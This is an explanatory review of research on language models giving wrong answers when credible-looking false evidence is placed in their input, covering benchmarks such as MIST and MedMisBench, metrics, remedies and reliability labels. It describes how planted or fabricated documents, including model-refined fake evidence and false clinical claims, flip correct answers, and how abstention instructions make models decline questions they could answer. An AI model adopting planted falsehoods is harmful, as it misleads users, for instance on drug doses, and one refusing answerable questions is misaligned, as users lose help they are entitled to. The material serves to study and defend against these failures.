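# Remedies for errors that language models make when credible-looking evidence misleads them

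## What misleading-evidence errors are and why they are hard to fix

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it retains many facts from that training, which it can state without looking anything up. Researchers call this parametric knowledge; a plainer term is stored knowledge. In most working systems, a user or another program also gives the model text to read, such as web pages, medical notes or company files, and the model answers from both that text and its stored knowledge.

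A misleading-evidence error is a wrong answer that a language model gives because of evidence in its input and would not have given without it. When the input contains a false claim that looks credible, the model often adopts it, even on questions that it answers correctly with nothing to read. In May 2024, for example, a search engine advised its users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) traces the advice to two retrieved pages, a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. Both answers were faithful to their sources. Without the forum thread, the same model would presumably not have suggested glue, which distinguishes the error from plain ignorance.

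A misleading-evidence error is easy to confuse with a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model makes up with no source behind it. Both can occur in the same test. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered questions that each came with a passage containing a planted false answer. Of the 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 4.3% were correct, and 36.2% were wrong in some other way. A remedy for misleading evidence should reduce the repetitions. Whether it also reduces the other wrong answers depends on whether the passage caused them or the model would have failed on those questions anyway.

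Misleading-evidence errors differ from sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the opinion of the person it is talking to. A misleading document can cause an error even when the user has no opinion, though the distinction blurs when a user pastes in an article and adds that it seems right. Prompt injection is a security problem in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and the model obeys it as if the user had typed it. A false sentence about a drug dose contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands will let it through. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its goal is a correct answer whether the added context is good or bad, and refusing to engage with the text does not achieve that.

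### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the misleading evidence reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Designers adopted RAG largely to reduce hallucination. Pham Van and Tran point out that it rests on the assumption that retrieved text is more reliable than the model's memory.

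A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a document and the model's stored knowledge, or between two documents. Either side can be wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated training data, erroneous documents and deliberate misinformation as causes. When the training data are outdated, the model should follow the document.

Luo and colleagues gave five recent models multiple-choice questions that all five reliably answered correctly on their own, and added a document supporting a wrong option. The models chose the document's answer most of the time on every question set except FaithEval, an older set whose documents make overtly counterfactual claims. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer, although some still followed the document.

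Developers can alter this behaviour after the initial training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to one prompt, a rule scores them, and training makes the answers that score well relative to the group more likely.

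### What misleads a model

Misleading input takes at least three forms, and a remedy that works on one may fail on another. The first is a bare assertion or hint of the wrong answer, with no reason given. The second is a document with wrong content that includes reasons or data, though a reader with the right knowledge could find the error. A third is fabricated evidence, such as an alleged leaked report or an invented expert's statement, that nobody can refute from the text alone because it is coherent and contradicts nothing widely known.

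Evidence can mislead a model even when it is true. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a false context led models to choose the wrong option it supported on an average of 75.38% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly. A context that was true but did not apply to the question, such as a dosing rule for adults next to a question about a child, did so on 29.26%. OLMo-2-13B raised the second average with a rate of 72.79%, but the other five models still averaged 20.55%. Checking documents for factual accuracy would not prevent the errors caused by true contexts.

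Some of the most detailed measurements of these errors come from medicine. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 10,932 medical questions and had a language model write 48,889 false sentences supporting the wrong options. Each tested model answered the plain question first and then the same question with one false sentence added. Across 11 model configurations, mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the originally correct answers became wrong. Most of those changed to the option that the false sentence supported. When the models saw a sentence for every option, including a true one for the right answer, mean accuracy recovered to 70.5%, though 18.7% of the originally correct answers still became wrong.

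The effect of a false statement depended heavily on its apparent source. Sentences styled as guidelines or other clinical documents overturned 69.5% of correct answers, plain unattributed statements overturned 65.2%, and claims attributed to a patient overturned 18.5%.

A 14-member panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers checked a sample of the benchmark. In 84.3% of the 89 completed reviews, the reviewer found that the original answer stayed correct after the false sentence was added. For the remainder, a changed answer may not be a clear error, so the headline figures are probably somewhat noisy. The panel also reviewed responses from three strong model configurations and judged 38.2% of these cases to be wrong answers that incorporated the false claim and could do serious harm.

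All of these sentences had some medical content. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) reused 8,627 of the questions and paired each fabricated clinical claim with a bare assertion that the same wrong option was correct. All three models tested chose the wrong option more often with the assertion than with the fabricated claim, by 10 to 27 percentage points. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, chose it 21% of the time with the fabricated claim and 49% of the time with the assertion. For a much smaller open model, the figures were 63% and 73%.

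The model therefore accepted claims more often when they had less support, which is odd if it weighs reasons. Fabricated evidence may give the model something specific to reject, while a bare assertion does not. However, each cue was only a single sentence in a fixed place after a multiple-choice question, and a whole document can present far more invented evidence than one sentence. The finding therefore doesn't show that assertions are more dangerous than forged reports.

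Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole documents in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each with the clinical trial reports that experts considered sufficient to answer it. They replaced every mention of the treatment in the question and the reports with a made-up word, a different real medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Models could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

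Without the trial reports, the nine models sometimes answered "uncertain" about absurd treatments. When given the reports, they overwhelmingly took the results at face value. Replacing the real treatment with an absurd one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model, even when the models were told to read sceptically. The reasoning that models wrote before answering occasionally noted a problem and then explained it away. One model, for example, wrote that "SIM card" might refer to some flat, possibly absorbable material.

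How much of this counts as error is debatable. The models were asked what the given studies show, and the answers in question match the studies as edited. Mo and colleagues concede that models should generally follow the supplied text and that it is unclear when they should not. Following the trials is arguably correct for the made-up words, since nothing in the model's training contradicts them. But models treated heroin about the same way as a nonsense word, mostly without a caveat, which is much harder to defend.

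### Evidence that a reader cannot refute

In medicine, a knowledgeable reader can contradict a false threshold or an absurd treatment. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to create misleading evidence that such a reader could not contradict. Their test set, MisBelief, contains 4,800 instances across eight domains, including health, technology and sports. Each pairs a false claim, derived from a genuine news article, with fabricated evidence that language models refined over several rounds. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. The model under test rates the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the evidence.

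The table gives the mean scores for the hardest claims, which stay close to the true story and distort it subtly.

| Model | Belief without evidence | Belief with refined evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 3.36 |

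Every model moved from disbelief to the believing side of the scale. Averaged over all models and difficulty levels, the scores rose by 93.0%. The quality of the evidence made the difference: unrefined first drafts slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims, to 1.72. Advice changed too. In a test with 800 requests for advice, GPT-5 altered 29% of its suggestions after reading fabricated evidence, often from a cautious course to a riskier one. (Wan and colleagues also tried warnings about the intent behind the evidence, which lowered the belief scores.)

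Two of the seven models the study counts are the same model, Qwen-turbo, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The two settings scored nearly the same without evidence, but with it the reasoning version was clearly more easily misled. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason builds on the premises it receives and prioritizes their consistency over their truth. That may be right for Qwen-turbo, but more reasoning does not make every model easier to mislead. In the MedMisBench tests, the share of correct answers that GPT-5.4 lost fell from 39.6% to 36.1% with more reasoning effort, while the share for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 37.5% to 54.0%.

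Larger or newer models do not reliably solve the problem. Qwen2.5-72B gave false claims somewhat higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B did. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a similar trend in the Qwen3 family, where larger models were better at learning from examples in their input but worse at resisting misleading ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent commercial model, scored only 13.56% on that benchmark's measure of resistance.

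The 93.0% figure is hard to interpret, partly because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's belief in the easiest claims more than doubled, from 1.19 to 2.86, but stayed below the midpoint. All the claims in the set are also false. A sensible person who read a coherent file of evidence for an unfamiliar news story would also become more inclined to believe it, so scores on false claims alone cannot show whether the models updated too much or gave the evidence the weight it would normally deserve.

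### Why checkable questions are the easier case

A question is checkable if the model can answer it by its own reasoning or from stored knowledge, and so can test the evidence against that answer. For example, the model can add up a column of figures again if a document gives the wrong sum, but it has nothing to compare the document with if it misreports what a company's board decided last week.

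*SemVerBench* (2026) illustrates the favourable case, in which models resist false hints but use true ones. Its questions concern software version rules, and the answers can be worked out from those rules. On 61 hard items, a hedged false hint typically changed at most two answers, while a hedged true hint raised the accuracy of one model, Sonnet, from 67% to 97%. The hints were deliberately weak, though, so the contrast with the strong effect of assertions in medicine may be partly due to the hints' tentative wording as well as the kind of question.

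*ClashEval* (2024) found that the less confident a model is in its own answer, the more readily it follows a document that contradicts that answer. When the relevant knowledge is missing altogether, detecting false statements mostly fails. *MedFabric* (2026) paired correct medical statements with nearly identical fabricated ones. Without correct evidence for comparison, no detector scored much above 60% on macro F1, a combined accuracy measure, and human experts did not solve the task either. When the comparison evidence was wrong, detection fell below chance.

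Models that can check an answer don't always do so. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked how many settlements the Normans controlled and replies that the passage doesn't contain the figure. When asked about the same passage for the total population "given that" the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants, the model multiplies and answers 4,800. Four models flagged unsupported premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise could be used in a calculation. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a premise from the question can also be ordinary conditional reasoning. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in a setting where that explanation doesn't apply. When given misleading context, even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 12.9% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own.

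### The dilemma that every remedy faces

Misleading-evidence errors are hard to fix because models usually should follow the documents they receive, and developers train them to do so. A document may be newer than the training data, be private, or contain better information than the model has. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, a single true sentence raised all three models above 88% correct, including one that scored 47% without it. The same readiness to accept what they read led the models to wrong answers when the sentence was false, so making them more suspicious could also reduce the benefit of true evidence.

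A model that ignored all added text would do very well on a test made up only of misleading documents, but this blanket distrust would make it useless as a reader. Sun and colleagues contrast it with the goal of selective trust, which means rejecting misleading context while still using correct context.

Pham Van and Tran give the dilemma a mathematical form. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of documents whose answer is right. A system with a fixed rule for trusting documents then has the expected score

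S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its average score on right documents and S(0) its average on wrong ones. As π varies, this is a straight line. The best score open to someone who knows π is a convex curve that never falls below any of these lines, so a rule that is ideal for one collection of documents loses ground in any collection that calls for a different rule.

Pham Van and Tran gave two models the same questions with right and with wrong context, and counted correct minus wrong answers per hundred questions. With the larger model, methods that relied on the context scored between 64 and 72 when it was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Two methods that relied on the model's memory avoided those losses but scored only 40 and 1 when the context was right. A system that scores 70 with right documents and −60 with wrong ones would average 57 if 90% of its documents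 were right, and 5 if half were. If fewer than about 46% were right, its average would be negative, which is worse than not answering at all.

Pham Van and Tran found that a standard measure of how far a document shifts the model's predictions was higher for wrong documents than for right ones. Among the wrong documents, however, it was practically the same whether the model's own answer was correct or not. The measure could therefore be used to detect a conflict, but not to decide which side to believe. So they built a system that takes π as a setting and separately estimates how reliable the model's own knowledge is. With π set to the true share, the system beat the best fixed rule by up to 26 points, but the gains disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

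## How to test whether a remedy works

A test that uses only false documents cannot distinguish a model that trusts selectively from one that distrusts every document. Sun and colleagues therefore ask the model each question four times, changing only the text that comes with it. The right answer and the answer format stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from that text or from chance variation between runs.

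A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose questions with a right answer that a person can verify without any added text, and pick a plausible wrong answer for each.
2. Write a misleading text that supports the wrong answer, a correct text that supports the right one, and an irrelevant text that supports neither. All three should resemble each other in style and apparent source.
3. Run the untreated model on every question with no context and with each of the three texts, in separate requests.
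4. Run the model with the remedy on the same material and compare the results question by question.

One of their questions asks for the fuel cost of a trip to a town 200 km away and back, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, at $2 a litre. The answer is $48. The plausible wrong answer, $24, covers only the outward journey.

| Condition | Added text | What a low score exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No context | None | The model cannot solve the question, or the remedy has damaged its reasoning |
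| Misleading | The official answer key gives 24 | The model follows false evidence |
| Correct | The official answer key gives 48 | The model fails to use good evidence |
| Irrelevant | The printed solutions leave this entry blank | Any extra text distracts the model |

A model that distrusts all context scores the same in all four conditions, and a model that trusts context selectively could match that score when the context is misleading. Their scores differ only when the context is correct, because it should help the selective model answer questions it cannot answer alone.

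Other counterfactual tests also change one thing at a time. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swaps the trust labels on sources and counts the verdicts that flip. Pham Van and Tran vary the evidence itself in GRACE, their set of questions about a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between entities). Each question comes in four versions: with the original facts, with a necessary link missing, with a wrong link in place of the right one, and with both the right and wrong links.

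Any test of a RAG system should include a separate condition with mixed evidence, since a search often returns good and bad documents together. The order of the documents also matters. In *MisleadQA*, models chose the false answer on 3.9% of the questions when the correct statement came first, and on 38.1% when the false statement came first.

### The MIST benchmark

Sun and colleagues built their four-condition test, MIST (Misleading Signal Testbed), in 2026. It contains 1,000 questions, each in four versions. They adapted 800 from nine existing test sets in mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. Annotators wrote the other 200 as longer, realistic tasks, such as comparing the costs of two subscriptions or applying a workplace policy.

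The MIST annotators all had at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One annotator prepared each question and its three texts, and another independently verified the answer and checked the texts. The misleading text was not allowed to introduce any fact that would make the wrong answer right. This check matters because, in the medical benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, reviewers confirmed that the original answer still held in only 84.3% of reviews. If the two annotators disagreed or had doubts, an adjudicator approved the question, asked for changes or rejected it.

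The misleading texts come from nine kinds of source, which Sun and colleagues call channels: answer keys, retrieved documents, lecture notes, teaching assistants' notes, search snippets, calculator notes, forum replies, the user's belief, and a mix of other sources. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the correct one. If the program cannot find an answer, it counts the response as wrong.

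### The correct-to-wrong rate

Accuracy with misleading context mixes two things, because a model may fail a question through ignorance or because the false text changed its answer. The correct-to-wrong rate, or SC2W, isolates the second:

SC2W = (questions right without context but wrong with misleading context) / (all questions right without context).

For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 945 of the 1,000 questions correctly without context. Its SC2W was 35.0%, meaning that with misleading context it got 331 of those 945 wrong and 614 still right. It answered 625 questions correctly in total with misleading context, so it also got about 11 right that it had missed without context, which SC2W does not count.

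The table gives results for 12 of the untreated models, in per cent.

| Model | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 84.7 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 84.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1 | 80.4 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8 | 76.6 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 19.2 |
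| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7 | 70.9 | 93.2 | 84.2 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 69.1 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 36.2 | 76.8 | 53.9 | 51.7 |

All 23 models that Sun and colleagues tested did worse with misleading context, by 17.1 points on average. Irrelevant text made little difference to most of them, so the losses come mainly from what the misleading text claims. A model's score without context is a poor guide to how well it resists misleading context. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored within a point of each other without context, but misleading context made Opus 4.7 lose about twice as many of its correct answers as Opus 4.8.

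Comparing SC2W between models requires care, because each model's rate covers only the questions it got right with misleading context. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower SC2W than Claude Opus 4.7, but it got fewer questions right, and those were probably the easier ones.

A remedy that damages a model can also lower its SC2W. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 900 questions correctly but gets 180 of them wrong when given misleading context, an SC2W of 20%. After the remedy, it answers only 800 correctly and gets 120 of those wrong with misleading context, so its SC2W falls to 15%. But only 680 answers now stay correct, down from 720. A tester can catch this by reporting accuracy with misleading context alongside SC2W, or by checking how the treated model does on the questions that the untreated model got right.

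*When Context Misleads* provides the closest evidence for some newer models. Its questions follow several worked examples of a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific law of physics. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real-world answer to 49.6% of the questions, the false rule's answer to 40.4%, and another answer to the rest. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all gave the false rule's answer more often than the real-world answer.

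The benchmark's main score, the Reality Rate, is the share of real-world answers among those that match either the real or the false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%. This does not mean its SC2W is 44.9%, because the Reality Rate does not require that the model knew the answer beforehand. Several consistent examples also probably put more pressure on a model than a single hint does.

### How well MIST detects blanket distrust

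MIST can detect blanket distrust of added text only if correct context noticeably improves the model's score, and strong models gain very little from correct context. Qwen3-4B scores 94.5% without context and 98.1% with correct context. If it ignored all added text, it would score 94.5% in every condition, with an SC2W of zero. Its average over the four conditions would rise from 86.9% to 94.5%, higher than any remedy achieved on that model in Sun and colleagues' tests. The only warning sign would be a loss of 3.6 points with correct context, or 2.5 points for GPT-5.5.

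The average therefore rewards the behaviour that the benchmark is meant to catch, although the separate scores still show it. This happens because most of the questions are checkable, so the model hardly needs the correct text. People use RAG largely for questions that the model cannot answer alone, and ignoring a good document does much more harm on those questions.

A tester should therefore add questions that the untreated model gets wrong without context, and report separately how many of these it gets right with correct context. GRACE comes closer to this, since the larger of its two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gave right answers 43.4% of the time and wrong answers 44.6% of the time without context.

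### Counting answers that the model declines to give

Some remedies reduce errors by making the model decline to answer. MisleadQA tested an instruction to use only context that applied to the question and to abstain when such context was missing or conflicting. When models saw a true statement that did not apply, the instruction roughly halved the share of misled answers, to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. Abstaining followed the instruction, but the models could answer all of these questions without any context. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the context was correct.

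The opposite change, in which a remedy turns refusals into wrong answers, can be just as easy to miss. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that gives the context more weight the more it shifts the model's predictions. In the 267 cases where Llama-3.1-8B knew the answer but received wrong context, the untreated model mostly declined to answer and was wrong in 19.9%, while AdaCAD was wrong in 69.7%. Both were right in only 11% to 13%, so a measure that counts only correct answers would rate them about equally. So would SC2W, which treats every answer that is no longer correct as lost.

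Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and recommends distinguishing three quantities: the share of questions the system answers, the error rate among those answers, and the error rate among all questions asked. The third is the product of the first two, so a system can lower it simply by answering less often.

### When a remedy pays

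Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often misleading and correct contexts occur. Suppose it raises accuracy by G percentage points on misleading context and lowers it by L points on correct context. If a share m of the contexts are misleading and the rest are correct, overall accuracy changes by

m · G − (1 − m) · L.

This is positive when m · G is greater than (1 − m) · L. Collecting the terms with m gives m · (G + L) > L, so the remedy pays only when

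m > L / (G + L).

In this invented example, remedy A raises accuracy by 20 points on misleading context and lowers it by 5 on correct context, so it breaks even when 5/25, or 20%, of contexts are misleading. Remedy B raises accuracy by 10 points on misleading context and lowers it by 1 on correct context, so it breaks even at 1/11, or about 9%. The table shows the overall change in accuracy, in points.

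| Misleading share | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.75 | −0.45 |
| 10% | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| 20% | 0 | +1.2 |
| 50% | +7.5 | +4.5 |

Remedy A looks twice as good as remedy B when tested only on misleading contexts, but in use it is the worse choice unless more than about 29% of contexts are misleading.

Real remedies vary widely on this trade-off. On MIST, a plain warning in the prompt helped Qwen3-4B with misleading context far more than it hurt it with correct context, while training Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading examples lowered its score with correct context by 22 points. The hypothetical Qwen3-4B that ignores all context would gain 32 points and lose 3.6, so it would break even on these questions if about 10% of the contexts were misleading. On questions it can't answer without context, L, the loss with correct context, would be much larger, and so would the break-even share.

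The rule follows from Pham Van and Tran's result that the score of any fixed method, plotted against the share of right contexts, is a straight line. The break-even point is where the lines for the treated and untreated models cross. The result assumes that deployments differ only in that share. If the false documents in a real system are more persuasive than those in the test, the measured G may be too high.

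Irrelevant contexts can be left out of the rule if the remedy does not affect them, and m is then the misleading share of the remaining contexts. The rule can also be adjusted when some errors do more harm than others. If following a false document does four times as much harm as ignoring a true one, 4G replaces G, and remedy A breaks even when m is 5/85, or about 6%.

A benchmark cannot supply m, because its designers choose the proportion of misleading contexts. Pham Van and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other, but that figure does not measure how often the context as a whole misleads. The people running a system can check a random sample of its contexts by hand, though a small sample may not show whether a remedy would help. If they found 20 misleading contexts among 200, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to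 15%. Remedy B would reduce accuracy at the low end of that range and improve it at the high end.

### Limits of the MIST results

Sun and colleagues used a single decoding seed, the number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing, so their margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. A model that guesses correctly once without context may miss the same question on the next run, and SC2W would count that miss as an effect of the misleading text.

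MisleadQA suggests that less secure correct answers can inflate the measured effect of misleading evidence. The researchers rearranged the answer options for a subset of 200 questions and kept only the questions that a model still answered correctly. About 62% of the originally correct answers survived, and the share misled by false context fell from 71.1% to 55.3%, so most of the effect remained. Repeating the run without context would give a tester a direct estimate of how many answers change by chance.

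The overall SC2W also depends on the mix of sources. GPT-5.5's 10.5% is an average across sources, whose rates range from 0% for a user's stated belief to 18.3% for answer keys and 25.5% for retrieved documents. Qwen3-4B changed 60.9% of its correct answers to wrong ones when shown answer keys and 15.8% when shown forum replies. The rate also varies with the type of question. GPT-5.5's was 0.7% on numerical questions and 26.4% on yes-or-no questions. For someone building a RAG system, the document figure is more relevant than the average, though it comes from only about 110 questions.

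Most of the misleading texts are short hints that state or strongly imply an answer, and even the retrieved documents are often only about a sentence long. They do not test how a model handles several pages of detailed false evidence. Sun and colleagues also warn that their rates measure susceptibility, not how often such errors occur in practice. GPT-5.5's SC2W of 10.5% means it lost about a tenth of its correct answers when every question came with a deliberately wrong hint.

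### Which source should prevail

In MIST, the right answer never depends on the added text, but in practice it often does. A document may report a change that happened after the model's training, or a user may ask what a document claims, whether or not it is true. To cover such cases, Huang proposes a test that would pair the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update, insufficient evidence, and an instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document. For each version, annotators would record which source should determine the answer.

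With those labels, a tester could count warranted and unwarranted changes of answer separately. A remedy that makes a model accept more verified updates is an improvement only if the model does not also accept more false ones. The labels would also help with debatable cases such as Mo and colleagues' altered trial reports.

Huang would also vary a source's authority separately from how persuasively it is written, for example by changing the date, the origin or the task instruction while keeping the candidate answers the same. This would show whether a model responds to good reasons for trusting a source or merely to confident prose. The proposal is untested, and it depends on annotators agreeing on which source deserves trust.

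Huang suggests two measures for a different experiment, on edits to a model's internal states, but they suit any remedy. The repair rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. One remedy corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 10 right answers wrong, while another corrects 150 and makes 100 wrong. Both add 50 correct answers, but their harm rates are 2% and 20%.

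## Telling the model how reliable each source is

A reliability label is a mark or score that tells the model how far to trust a source. Because it comes from outside the source's text, it can lower the model's trust in a false document that reads as well as a true one. Labels are also easy to add, because a developer only has to change the prompt, even with a commercial model that nobody outside the company can retrain. In principle, labels help the model follow the documents marked as reliable and discount the others.

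### How labels are made and used

The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify who published each document, usually from its web address.
2. Obtain a rating for that publisher.
3. Express the rating as a word, a number or a short note.
4. Put the label in the prompt with the document, and tell the model how to use it.

Reliability ratings often come from a media-rating service. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias and factual reliability. For outlets the site does not cover, they had a language model write a background note from Google searches on the publisher, its past ratings and its record of misinformation. Another model converted the note into a score between 0 and 1.

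A domain list, which sorts web addresses into a few categories, is simpler. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), which measures media literacy in language models, distinguishes edited publications such as encyclopedias, sites with user-written content such as forums, and material that is fictional or has no known author.

The most direct evidence of a source's reliability is its track record, or how often its earlier reports proved correct. Someone must have checked those reports, though, and checking them is easier for a company's regular suppliers or analysts than for the open web.

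A developer can also ask the model itself to rate each source. This takes almost no extra work, but the rating can only reflect what the model already associates with the source's name.

| Form of label | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Word | LOW trust | How much less weight the source deserves |
| Percentage | Correct 90% of the time | Whether the figure applies to this kind of question |
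| Track record | 7 of 8 earlier reports confirmed | Whether so few reports are representative |
| Background note | Publisher, bias, past misinformation | How the model should turn the note into a weight |

The label usually goes next to the document or just before the final instruction to answer. A system can also use the rating to remove documents or rank them lower before the model reads anything.

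### How far a label should move an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the right response to advice of known reliability. Suppose a question has four options, and the model's own reasoning gives A a probability of 70% and B, C and D 10% each. A source that is correct with probability r then recommends B. When the source is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options.

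If B is the right answer, the source names B with probability r. If B is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives

factor = 3r / (1 − r).

The model should multiply B's probability by this factor, leave the other three unchanged, and rescale all four to add up to 100%. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 2.7/0.1, or 27. B's 10% becomes 270, while A stays at 70 and C and D stay at 10 each. The total is 360, so B ends up with 270/360, or 75%.

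| Stated reliability | Factor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 3 | 58.3% | 25% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 27 | 19.4% | 75% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

When a question has four options, advice from a source that is right 25% of the time should not change the model's confidence in any of them, because a random guess is right equally often. If the source is right less than 25% of the time, its advice should lower the model's confidence in the option it recommends. If the source is never right, the model should rule that option out.

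The model should change its answer to B only in the last row. When the model splits its remaining probability evenly among the other options, as it does here, it should follow the source if the source's reliability is higher than the model's own probability of being right. In this example, that threshold is 70%.

The calculation also assumes that the label is accurate for this question and that the source's errors are independent of the model's. If both learned from the same faulty textbook, or if B is a common and tempting mistake, the advice deserves less weight. Its weight also depends on the number of options. With ten options, chance is 10%, so a source that is right 20% of the time weakly supports the option it names.

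### How models respond to stated reliability

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model answered every question first without advice and then with several kinds of advice in separate requests. One kind of advice was the sentence "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X," and other versions gave 50% or 20%. The sentence came right before the instruction to answer, and X was always the same wrong option for a given question.

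The table shows how often the models adopted that option, as a percentage of the questions they had answered correctly without advice. This measure is narrower than SC2W, which counts a change to any wrong answer. The last column shows the result when the sentence attributed the choice to "a subject expert" without a percentage.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable | Subject expert |
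|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 37.0 |

Gemma responded strongly to the percentage, and Claude responded only when it reached 90%. The percentage made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which rarely followed the advice, or to Qwen, which followed it about a quarter of the time. The smallest rates may not differ from zero. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after reading an irrelevant sentence, so some of these switches could be due to chance.

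Following a wrong answer from a source labelled 90% reliable is not in itself irrational, even though it gave Gemma what looks like the worst result among the percentage labels, 58.6%. The model had no evidence that the experimenters gave the source a wrong answer every time. Without advice, the four models answered only 49.2% of the questions correctly. A source that really was right 90% of the time would be much more accurate, and by Bayes' rule a model should follow it unless its confidence in its own answer was above 90%. The models were probably more confident than average on the questions they had got right, but the experiment did not measure confidence.

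On this view, GPT-5.4's steadiness may be a fault, since the model might also ignore good advice. The experiment cannot show whether it would, because the sources with percentages never gave a correct answer. The expert did in a separate condition, which allows a rough estimate of how reliable an expert must be for the advice to help. Accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence, 84.9% when the expert was right and 30.0% when the expert was wrong. Correct advice thus added 35 points and wrong advice took away about 20, so expert advice would improve accuracy overall if the expert was right more than about 36% of the time.

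Advice at chance level is a cleaner test, because no rational reader should move towards it. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran this test on two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5-2B. The prompt described a predictor that is right at a stated rate and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, as in the calculation above. They sampled 200 answers to each of 200 questions per model at every stated accuracy, so they could measure changes in probability as well as changes of answer.

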